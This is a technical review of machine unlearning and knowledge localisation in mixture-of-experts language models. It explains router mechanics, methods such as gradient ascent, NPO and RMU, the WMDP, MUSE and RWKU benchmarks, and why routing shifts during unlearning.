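# Expert-level unlearning and knowledge localisation in mixture-of-experts language models

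## What are experts, routers and unlearning?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a large language model that splits part of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token (a word or piece of a word). A component called the router picks which ones. A dense model instead uses all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on every token. The mixture-of-experts design allows a model to have a very large number of parameters but need only as much computation to run as a much smaller one. Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS and several recent Qwen models work this way.

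Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The demand for it comes from privacy and copyright law and from safety concerns. People can ask a company to delete their data, and retraining a large model from scratch for each request costs far too much. Models also absorb material on pathogens and cyberattacks from the web, and when a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download them and remove any filters around the model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that developers who publish weights have to deal with the hazardous knowledge itself.

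In expert-level unlearning, researchers look for the experts that handle the unwanted knowledge and change or delete those instead of adjusting the whole network. The literature is small and starts with *SEUF* (2024), by Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model typically keeps the attention but replaces the feed-forward network with N smaller ones, called experts (*Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token*, 2025).

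A token reaches the layer as a vector x, a long list of numbers that researchers call its hidden state. The router is a single matrix with one row per expert, and multiplying row $w_i$ by x gives expert i its score $s_i$. The layer keeps the k highest scores, runs those k experts on x and skips the rest. A softmax turns the k surviving scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of what the k experts produce:

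$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S(x)} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = w_i \cdot x$$

Here S(x) is the set of k experts with the highest scores and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the layer this way in *GRIP*. Zhuang and colleagues apply the softmax to all N scores before choosing the top k, so the weights of the chosen experts add up to less than 1. Both methods choose the same experts, because a softmax preserves the order of the scores.

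In a layer with four experts and k = 2, a token might give the experts scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The layer then runs experts 1 and 2, with weights 0.73 and 0.27. Expert 3 contributes nothing, though its score is only 0.1 below expert 2's. If a training step raises expert 3's score by 0.2, to 1.1, the layer runs experts 1 and 3 instead, with weights 0.71 and 0.29. More than a quarter of the weight has moved to a different set of parameters, even though expert 2's own parameters haven't changed.

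*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes top-k routing as a piecewise rule, in which different regions of the input space activate different sets of experts. Near a border between regions, a tiny change to the router's rows or to its input x can change which experts are active, and x changes whenever an earlier layer is altered. Unlearning can change both the rows and x. The resulting change in which experts the router picks for the same text is called expert selection shift.

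Many designs add shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. *EMO* (2026) adds the sum of their outputs, without router weights, to the router-weighted sum of the routed experts' outputs. DeepSeek's engineers used shared experts to capture common knowledge, so that the routed experts would duplicate less of it. Shared experts make it harder to remove knowledge by deleting routed experts, because whatever a shared expert has learned about the topic remains.

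Current models have many experts. The first two rows below come from *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) and the last two from Jin and colleagues.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Always active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | a dense feed-forward network |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | a shared expert |

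Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 10,240 routed experts in all, and each token passes through 320 of them, about 3%. Each token uses eight routed experts per layer, and there are roughly 400 trillion possible sets of eight in a single layer.

### The unlearning objective and four ways to pursue it

Most unlearning methods start from two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents what must stay. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result: a model that behaves as if its developer had trained it on the retain set alone. Building that model is usually too expensive, so practical methods train the existing one further on a compromise between two losses:

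$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets. The forget loss $\ell_f$ goes down as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ goes up as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets how much that damage counts. Nothing in the formula refers to where the knowledge sits. Any change that lowers the sum will do, and in a mixture-of-experts model that includes a change of route.

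Gradient ascent is the simplest method and has no retain term. It reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues show that it often fails because the push to raise the error on a text stays just as strong after the model has unlearned that text. The model therefore keeps moving away from its starting point and ends up producing gibberish on every subject.

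Gradient difference adds a retain term, so that training raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. How well this works seems to depend heavily on the model. Jin and colleagues used it to lower Gemma 4's score on a hazardous-biology test from 78.9% to 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the model's school mathematics score also fell from 71.4% to 40.5%. The same method lowered Qwen3.5's hazardous-biology score only from 83.2% to 81.0%.

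Negative preference optimization, or NPO, repairs the runaway push. Write r for the probability that the current model gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set, where β is a constant that the researcher picks. This amounts to gradient ascent with each step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the text becomes improbable. With a retain loss added, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of a set of invented author biographies. Earlier methods already struggled at a tenth of it.

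RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on hidden states instead of outputs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, draw one random direction u and keep it fixed throughout. At one chosen layer, the forget loss drags the hidden state h of every forget-set token toward a long vector c·u, while the retain loss holds retain-set tokens close to their hidden states $h_0$ in the original model:

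$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the hazardous topic comes up. The method updates weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

### The tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in its published version; an earlier version had 4,157. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and they kept to knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, so that the test would not serve as a manual. Researchers take a model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most likely. The forget sets are separate texts, with PubMed papers for biology and GitHub documents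 for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

Researchers usually check for that damage with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Li and colleagues used RMU to lower the dense model Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its MMLU score fell by one point. In Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, RMU lowered the biology score from 74.8% to 34.0% and the MMLU score from 68.2% to 67.1%. However, an average over many subjects can hide losses in a few of them. In Zephyr, RMU also unintentionally removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

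*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that deals with copyright and privacy. It uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as forget sets, and scores a model on six criteria. Two measure how closely the model's output overlaps with the original when it continues a passage and when it answers questions about the text. A third measures whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. The other three cover performance on the retain set, large forget sets and repeated requests. Of the eight methods tested on dense models with 7 billion parameters, only one avoided severe privacy leakage. Zhu and colleagues used MUSE in their experiments, but Zhuang and colleagues left it out because it requires training the model on the texts first, and mixture-of-experts models are notoriously unstable to train.

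*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people. It has 13,131 probes of what a model can still reveal about them, more than half of which are adversarial prompts designed to elicit the facts. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring facts that the model should retain. *RWKU* provides only the names, not an official forget set, so Zhuang and colleagues used Wikipedia descriptions of 100 of the people. They scored the answers by overlap with the correct text, with zero as the ideal. A model that answers in gibberish also scores zero, so this score means little without an MMLU score.

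### Suppression and erasure

Unlearning can suppress knowledge, which makes it hard to elicit but leaves it in the weights, or erase it from the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats these as the ends of a scale, with partly weakened knowledge in between. It reserves "true forgetting" for removal that holds even against an attacker who has the weights, and calls that an open challenge for large models. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), puts methods that don't aim for true removal in a separate category and defends them as pragmatic, because true removal may require changing every parameter and is hard to guarantee.

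Papers do not all define unlearning the same way. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. RMU and NPO meet this definition, though according to the paper a little further training can restore some of what they removed. This looser definition may be good enough for a model that users reach only through a company's website, but it is too weak for downloadable weights, since anyone who has them can train the model further.

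A WMDP score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, does not show whether unlearning removed a model's knowledge or only made it inaccessible. A model that never saw any virology would score this low, but so would one that kept all its virology knowledge if RMU had scrambled the hidden states it needs to produce the answer. In mixture-of-experts models, unlike dense ones, the score may also drop because the router sends virology tokens to experts with no useful knowledge of the subject, leaving the experts that have it unused and unchanged.

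Li and colleagues recognised the problem and tested their RMU models with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the hidden states. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign of real removal. *Compared to What?* (2026) suggests this was optimistic. It tests such diagnostics on models built to have a known internal state, some that never learned a fact and others that learned it and then had it suppressed. Judged by probes, NPO (and RMU on one of the two models) seemed to have removed the facts, yet the same models relearned them much faster than a model that had never been taught them. They also gave the correct answer a far lower probability than a never-taught model does. That is suspicious, because nothing should push the probability down in a model with no trace of the fact.

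### Why experts look like natural units for removal

In a dense model, knowledge of virology shares parameters with the rest of biology and probably with much else, so researchers have to decide for themselves which parameters to treat as virology. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts. Each expert is identified by its layer and its number within that layer, and a researcher can count how often a given kind of text uses it. Deleting an expert means removing its weights and its row in the router from the file, after which the layer picks its top k from the experts that remain. Jin, Ma and colleagues point out that experts are separate in this way, and that developers can add them as well as remove them. If the knowledge was only in the deleted expert, removing that expert erases the knowledge in the strict sense, and anyone who wants it back has to teach it to the model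 again.

The argument so far is about how the files are organised, and the knowledge may not be organised the same way. Expert-level unlearning relies on the hypothesis that most of what a model has learned about a hazardous topic is stored in a few experts, and that changing or deleting them removes it with little effect on everything else. The name "expert" makes this sound more likely than it is, because ordinary training doesn't involve assigning subjects to experts. An expert that is often active on virology papers may be processing Latin names or citation formats. Deleting it would then make the model worse at handling a lot of harmless text and leave its knowledge of virology intact. The knowledge could also be duplicated across many experts, or stored in the attention layers and shared experts, which every token uses.

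## Is knowledge of a topic stored in particular experts?

Deleting experts removes a topic cleanly only if text on the topic uses some experts more than others, those experts store the knowledge, and they store little else. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

To show that a topic relies on particular experts, a researcher must count how often the router chooses them both on texts about the topic and on other texts, because it may choose some experts often whatever the subject. To show that those experts store the knowledge, the researcher must switch them off and ask the model the same questions about the topic again. The test is then repeated with the same number of random experts switched off, in case losing any that many would harm the answers. Showing that the experts are exclusive to the topic requires checking what else the model loses, or finding out which other topics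 use them.

### Usage

Zhuang and colleagues ran the WMDP forget texts through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed experts per layer and uses 6 of them for each token. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process 6/64 of them, or about 9%. Instead, about 6 to 9 experts in each layer received most of the tokens, and the others formed a long tail. They concluded that unlearning the topic means removing the knowledge in these experts, but the counts show only how often the experts are used.

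The experts used most for one topic may also be used most for every other topic. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the small open model OLMoE. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and listed the experts with the highest average router weight in each. They then compared pairs of lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on either, which gave an average of 0.87 in all three models. (Two lists of six experts that share five score 0.71.) In one of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's later layers, four of the 64 experts received 70% of the routing weight. Wang, Xu and colleagues call such a group a standing committee. In OLMoE and Qwen3, the experts in this group handled words like "which", "the" and "in" across domains, while technical terms went to many different experts depending on context.

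So a researcher who deletes the experts that virology texts use most may end up deleting the committee. When Wang, Xu and colleagues disabled it in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. On a test of hazardous biology, a collapse like that could be mistaken for successful unlearning. They didn't run a control that disabled random experts, so it's unclear how much of the damage is due to the committee in particular. The figure of 0.87 may also be too high for ordinary text, because they read the router's weights at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end similarly whatever the subject.

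There is also a rival account of what the router responds to. The developers of OpenMoE, an early open model, reported in 2024 that its routing depended on the token itself and hardly at all on the context. On that account, the experts that are busy on virology papers might be responding only to the vocabulary. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a broader explanation. If W is the router's matrix, two tokens with hidden states x and x′ satisfy

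$$\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W \rVert \,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and mostly the same experts. There is also a proof of a tighter version, which measures similarity mainly along the directions in which hidden states vary most. But tokens with very different hidden states can also go to the same experts.

In the first layers, the hidden state mostly reflects the token's identity, and attention then gradually mixes in context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and recorded the routing in GPT-OSS-20B. The first layer routed the word to largely the same experts in both texts, and the overlap shrank in later layers. Token identity thus seems to explain routing fairly well in early layers but badly in late ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE behaved differently because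 it had too little training.

The same reasoning explains why the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 saw different domains use different experts. Texts from different domains have different hidden states on average. The usage claim holds at this coarse level but is less reliable at a finer one. In the late layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts as the model read them. The experts diverged only once the model began to write its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also kept only the 12 of 32 experts in each of the last two layers that were busiest on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but much more on answers.

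This matters for unlearning because researchers count which experts the model uses while reading forget-set texts, and it could use different experts to write an answer about the topic. But Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick did not find a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers.

### Storage

The most careful test of storage so far relies on the fact that language models often answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, compared the routing in the two cases. Because the question is the same, an expert that is more active when the answer is right is probably connected to that fact, rather than to the subject in general or to quiz questions.

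Bandarkar and colleagues put 783 factual questions to GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, and to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each question came in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset. GLM-4.5-Air answered 482 of them correctly in some languages but not others, and only these questions were useful for the analysis. For each question and language, the researchers averaged every expert's router weight over the whole prompt and answer, then subtracted that expert's usual weight in the language. They selected an expert if its weights ranked significantly higher in the languages with correct answers (one-sided Mann-Whitney test, p ≤ 0.05) and the gap between the median weights of the two groups of languages exceeded a threshold.

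To avoid general-purpose experts, they left out the first and last few layers, excluded the roughly 5% of experts that were among the busiest on many different questions, and took no more than 25 experts per question.

To check the selection, the researchers gave every expert selected for a question the lowest score in its layer, so that the router chose others, and asked the question again in every language. One control switched off the same number of random experts. Another switched off the experts selected for a different question, which would also impair the model's answers if the method had only found experts for answering quiz questions in general.

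| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the method found experts | 381 | 325 |
| Average number of experts per question | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost without the question's own experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost without another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost without random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions with no correct answer left in any language | 69 (18%) | 38 (12%) |

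Switching off about 20 of GLM-4.5-Air's 5,760 routed experts eliminated nearly half of its correct answers. That is more than six times the loss from switching off another question's experts, which is good evidence that particular facts depend on particular experts. The last row matters most for unlearning and is less encouraging. GLM-4.5-Air could still answer 82% of the questions correctly in at least one language, so anyone who wanted the fact could ask in that language.

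These facts were also fragile. The method can only be applied to facts that the model gets wrong in some languages, and even among these, switching off experts worked markedly less well when the model had originally been right in more than 80% of the languages. Hazardous knowledge that appears in many papers is presumably more robust.

Experts that handle languages rather than facts can't fully explain the method's results. Bandarkar and colleagues repeated one part of the experiment with English paraphrases instead of translations. The experts they found this way still accounted for 34.5% of GLM-4.5-Air's correct answers, compared with 50.1% with translations.

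It is harder to say whether the experts store the facts. Bandarkar and colleagues say their method finds experts the model needs for retrieval, which may only perform a step in retrieving facts stored elsewhere. They also tried the opposite intervention, raising the experts' router scores in every language, but this didn't help the model answer.

Another of their results points to redundancy. Switching off experts, even ones chosen at random, turned about 4% of GLM-4.5-Air's wrong answers into right ones, compared with a normal variation of about 2% between runs. They take this to mean that the model can sometimes reach the same fact by a different route. Some of the answers that survived may have done so for the same reason, in which case the selected experts did matter but were not the only route to the fact. The method would then be more useful for interpretability research than its success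 rate suggests, but switching off the selected experts would not be enough to delete the fact.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, approached the question through neurons, the smallest working parts of an expert. For each token, a neuron produces a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the expert's output. Let v be what the neuron adds, g the router's weight for its expert and u the hidden state before the expert layer. The neuron's importance is then the amount by which it raises the log probability of the right answer:

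$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid u + g\,v) \;-\; \log p(\text{answer} \mid u)$$

For each of 12 kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, they took the 100 most important neurons and ranked the experts by how many of these neurons each contained. They then blocked the top one, five or ten experts. The table gives some of the results for blocking ten. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, in which a question counts as 1 if the right answer is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on.

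| Kind of knowledge | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Age suggested by an occupation | 0.22 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.58 |

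The results vary by model and by kind of knowledge. Blocking ten of Qwen1.5-MoE's 1,440 routed experts nearly halved its score on capitals but barely affected its score on languages. Blocking only the five highest-ranked experts lowered the capitals score from 0.71 to 0.68, so nearly all of the loss came with the next five. Either the ranking is a poor guide to which experts matter, or the model can do without the first five as long as it has the others. Mixtral lost little on most kinds of knowledge, even though ten experts are 4% of its total. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers created its experts by copying parts of a dense model, which would have left the experts much alike.

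These experiments are weaker evidence than the cross-lingual ones. Li, Wang and colleagues report no control with random experts, and one is needed because the scores for occupations and ages in the last row of the table rose by as much as 0.23 after the blocking. A change of that size may therefore not mean anything, at least where the model scored poorly to start with. The abstract also gives OLMoE's loss on geographic tasks as 76%, but in the table in the paper the score for capitals falls to 0.76, which is a loss of 24%.

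Their finding about shared experts may be more important for unlearning. In Qwen1.5-MoE, about 75 of the 100 most important neurons were in shared experts, so deleting routed experts cannot remove them. An even split would have put only 50 there, because the shared part of each layer is as wide as the four routed experts that a token uses. But with only the shared experts running, the right answer was among the model's top ten guesses just 3% of the time. Adding one routed expert per layer raised this to 82%, close to the complete model's 85%.

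### Exclusivity

Experts that matter for one fact evidently matter for others too. Bandarkar and colleagues report that most of the experts they found for a question were unique to it, but different questions must often have shared experts. In GLM-4.5-Air, they selected about 20 experts for each of 381 questions, some 7,800 selections in all, from layers containing only 4,480 experts. In the blocking experiments, expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE was among the top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces, and expert 8 in layer 14 of OLMoE was among the top five for both the colours of fruit and the categories of objects.

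*RouterInterp* (2026) proposes the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which would explain this. According to this hypothesis, an expert covers a scattered collection of micro-domains rather than one coherent domain. Each micro-domain is a fine-grained feature of some larger domain. The router might then often select an expert for virology papers because of one narrow feature of them, even though the expert's other micro-domains have nothing to do with biology.

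To see how topics share an expert, one has to look inside it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, developed a measure for this called routing-aware magnitude profiling, or RAMP. It scores neuron i of expert e on a collection of texts D by how much the neuron adds to the layer's output:

$$I_{e,i}(D) = \Big(\sum_{t \in D} \big[\,g_e(t)\,a_{e,i}(t)\,\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert w_{e,i} \rVert$$

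Here $g_e(t)$ is the router's weight for the expert on token $t$, which is zero if the expert isn't selected. The neuron's activation on that token is $a_{e,i}(t)$, and $w_{e,i}$ is the fixed vector it adds to the output. Suppose the router gives the expert weights of 0.3 and 0.4 on two tokens, and the neuron's activation is 10 on both. The products are 3 and 4, and the root of their summed squares is 5. If $w_{e,i}$ has length 2, the neuron scores 10. A neuron can score low because its activations on the texts are small or because the router rarely selects its expert.

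Zhou and colleagues applied the measure to six models and nine groups of texts, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. In each layer, they took the 6.25% of neurons that scored highest for each group. Sets taken from two halves of the same group shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Sets from different groups shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share about 6%. So some neurons specialise in a domain, at least in the sense that they contribute far more to it than to other domains.

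Part of this gap reflects usage, because a neuron's score grows with the number of tokens that the router sends to its expert. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, the gap narrowed but remained, with 49% to 64% overlap within a domain and 16% to 27% between domains. To test the token-identity account, they repeated the comparison using only the token types that appeared in every group of texts, between 6 and 11 depending on the model. Between 74% and 91% of the gap remained. The same word therefore activates different neurons in a medical text and in a mathematical one, which a difference in vocabulary cannot explain.

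The specialised neurons are concentrated in some experts but far from confined to them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they make up 6.25% of a layer's neurons, or 6,144, which would exactly fill eight experts. The 13 experts with the most of these neurons held 67% of them on average, compared with about 10% expected by chance, and the other 115 experts held the rest.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for experts in which a domain has more than its share of exclusive neurons, meaning neurons in the top set of only one group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 16% of experts qualified for a typical domain, or roughly 21 per layer, and they contained 83% of its exclusive neurons. On new texts, these experts received 40% of the router's choices for their own domain and 14% for the others. As a rough estimate, deleting them from every layer would therefore leave 60% of the domain's routing choices untouched and disrupt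 14% of the choices for other domains, nearly as much as deleting 21 random experts per layer would. The case for deletion is weaker still in Qwen1.5-MoE, where such experts received 27% of the choices for their own domain and 23% for the others.

Even where two domains share an expert, they tend to use different neurons within it. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the neuron sets of two domains would overlap by 29% to 49% if every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for all texts, so that only the routing differed. The overlap they observed was only 15% to 24%. Expert-level counts cannot show this difference, and they may not show changes over time either. During OLMoE's training, there were periods in which at most 5% of the routing moved between experts while the importance of the neurons inside them shifted considerably.

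The sets of neurons depend on the form of a text as well as its subject. Neurons for ordinary text and for multiple-choice questions on the same subject overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for texts of the same form. This complicates research on WMDP, where the forget sets are papers and documents but the test is multiple choice. A method that uses papers to select its targets may miss much of what the model uses in the test.

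Zhou and colleagues also zeroed the top 10% of neurons for one domain at a time in six models, then tested each model on tasks from that domain. Without the neurons for code, all six models scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests. Without those for mathematics, they scored at most about 1% on school mathematics problems. As a control, the researchers removed a random 10% of neurons, which never lowered a model's score by more than 16 points on any task. Removing the neurons for medicine had a milder effect, and five of the models lost 5 to 38 points on a test of biomedical questions. The sixth model's score rose, but only because it had been answering "maybe" to nearly every question and stopped doing so.

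These experiments show that the models need the neurons, but not that the neurons are exclusive to a domain. Zhou and colleagues tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain and did not exclude neurons that several domains share, so a model that scores zero on programming may also have lost much of its ability in mathematics.

### The expert as a unit of removal

Whole experts are awkward to delete because each contains neurons that the model also uses for other domains, while much of what it uses for a given topic lies in other experts and, in some models, in the shared ones. Deleting the few experts most active on a topic may therefore hurt an ordinary model's general abilities and still leave much of the knowledge behind. Deletion makes more sense if a developer first trains the model to put the knowledge into experts added for that purpose.

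Changing an expert's weights is more promising than deleting the expert, because two domains that share an expert mostly rely on different neurons in it. Training could in principle damage one domain's neurons and spare the other's. The choice of experts still matters a great deal. The evidence suggests choosing them by comparing their use on forget-set and retain-set text, then checking the result against randomly chosen experts. Choosing the busiest experts risks changing the "standing committee", the experts used heavily across domains.

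Even a good choice of experts wouldn't show that a topic's knowledge is stored only in them, because the router can select others. Bandarkar and colleagues forced the router to use other experts by switching some off, and the model often still answered correctly. Unlearning can also cause the router to select different experts unintentionally, which is called expert selection shift.

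## Why do routers choose different experts during unlearning?

Expert selection shift came to light because unlearning methods that worked on dense models did badly on mixture-of-experts models. Zhuang and colleagues applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU to the mixture-of-experts models Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and to the dense models LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The aim was to remove the cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They tuned each method for each model, kept the best result, and compared the loss on WMDP with the loss on MMLU. The mixture-of-experts models generally lost far more of their general ability. Their scores, in per cent, were:

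| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Gradient difference | 29.6 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 39.3 |
| NPO | 34.5 | 46.1 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |

MMLU also has four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen1.5-MoE scored less than five points above that on both tests, so it had lost nearly all of the general knowledge that MMLU tests as well as its knowledge of cybersecurity.

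The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the dense models came from other developers, had different sizes and learned from different data. Each experiment also ran only once. The results depended on tuning too, since RMU's published settings for mixture-of-experts models failed to remove the knowledge from either model and Zhuang and colleagues had to find new ones. A collapse isn't inevitable, either. The WMDP paper had applied RMU to Mixtral, which lost only about one point on MMLU, though Zhuang and colleagues fairly describe this as an ad hoc test of a single method.

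To find out why the routers' choices changed, researchers recorded which experts the routers picked for forget-set text during gradient ascent. The overlap with the original choices fell steadily, and the forget loss fell with it. The overlap also fell when the researchers froze the routers' weights.

They then applied gradient ascent to only some of the parameters. Training only the routers took Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score from 41.9% to 25.3% without changing any expert's weights. Everything the experts had stored was still there, but MMLU fell to 29.8%, so the model could no longer use most of it. Training only the experts had almost the same result, with 25.4% on WMDP and 32.4% on MMLU. DeepSeek-V2-Lite behaved similarly. Routing can therefore shift because of changes to the router's weights or to the hidden states that reach it.

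### Changes to the router's weights

How a loss acts on a router follows from the formula for the layer's output. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, work it out for reinforcement learning, but the derivation holds for any loss. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and let $a_i = \delta \cdot E_i(x)$, which measures how strongly the output of expert i pushes the loss up. If the router's softmax covers only the chosen experts, then for each of them

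$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = g_i\Big(a_i - \sum_{j \in S(x)} g_j\,a_j\Big)$$

and for the other experts the gradient is zero. Training moves each score against its gradient. The score of a chosen expert falls if the expert pushes the loss up more than the weighted average of the chosen experts does, and rises if it pushes less. In unlearning, the forget loss is high when the model predicts forget-set text well, so the scores that fall tend to belong to the experts that help with the prediction.

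The earlier layer, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, runs experts 1 and 2 with weights 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose that expert 1 supplies the virology knowledge, with $a_1 = 1$, and that expert 2 interferes with it, with $a_2 = -1$. The weighted average is 0.46, so the gradients are 0.73 × 0.54 = 0.39 for expert 1 and 0.27 × (−1.46) = −0.39 for expert 2. Training lowers the first score and raises the second by the same amount. Once expert 1's score has dropped by more than 1.1, it falls below expert 3's, and the layer runs experts 2 and 3 instead. The forget loss has improved even if expert 1 itself has not changed.

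A training step on one token also changes the router's scores for other tokens. The score is $w_i \cdot x$, so the step changes the row $w_i$ by a multiple of x. For a different token with hidden state x′, this changes the score by the same multiple of $x \cdot x'$. Harmless biology tokens presumably have hidden states similar to those of virology tokens, so their scores will move in the same direction unless the retain loss counteracts the change.

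Zhu and colleagues argue that changing the router is an easier way to lower the loss than changing the experts, because one small matrix controls every expert in its layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer has about 262,000 router parameters and roughly 600 million expert parameters. They also observed larger gradients for the routers than for the experts, which suggests that a given amount of movement lowers the loss more in the router. But this is weaker evidence for their argument than it looks, because they trained with AdamW, which rescales the steps so that parameters with large gradients don't move much further than the rest.

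### Changes to the router's inputs

Freezing the routers fixes $w_i$ but not x. If unlearning changes an expert in an early layer, the hidden state that reaches a later router moves by some amount Δx, and each score there changes by $w_i \cdot \Delta x$. In the example, expert 3 replaces expert 2 as soon as

$$(w_3 - w_2) \cdot \Delta x > s_2 - s_3 = 0.1$$

The layer then adds a different expert's output to a hidden state that had already shifted, so the next router's input may be even further from the original.

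RMU deliberately distorts the hidden states that routers use to choose experts, so different choices are close to unavoidable. Zhuang and colleagues let RMU modify experts only in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, so any routing shift after the seventh layer must have come from altered inputs.

Research on quantisation supports the same explanation. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes the results of almost every calculation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a 2026 comparison in which only the routers' weights kept full precision. The highest-scoring expert still changed in 31% of cases, and the set of chosen experts changed in 87%. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantised OLMoE to 4 bits, with and without quantising its routers. Leaving the routers unquantised reduced the routing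 changes by only a fifth, so about four fifths came from changes in the routers' inputs.

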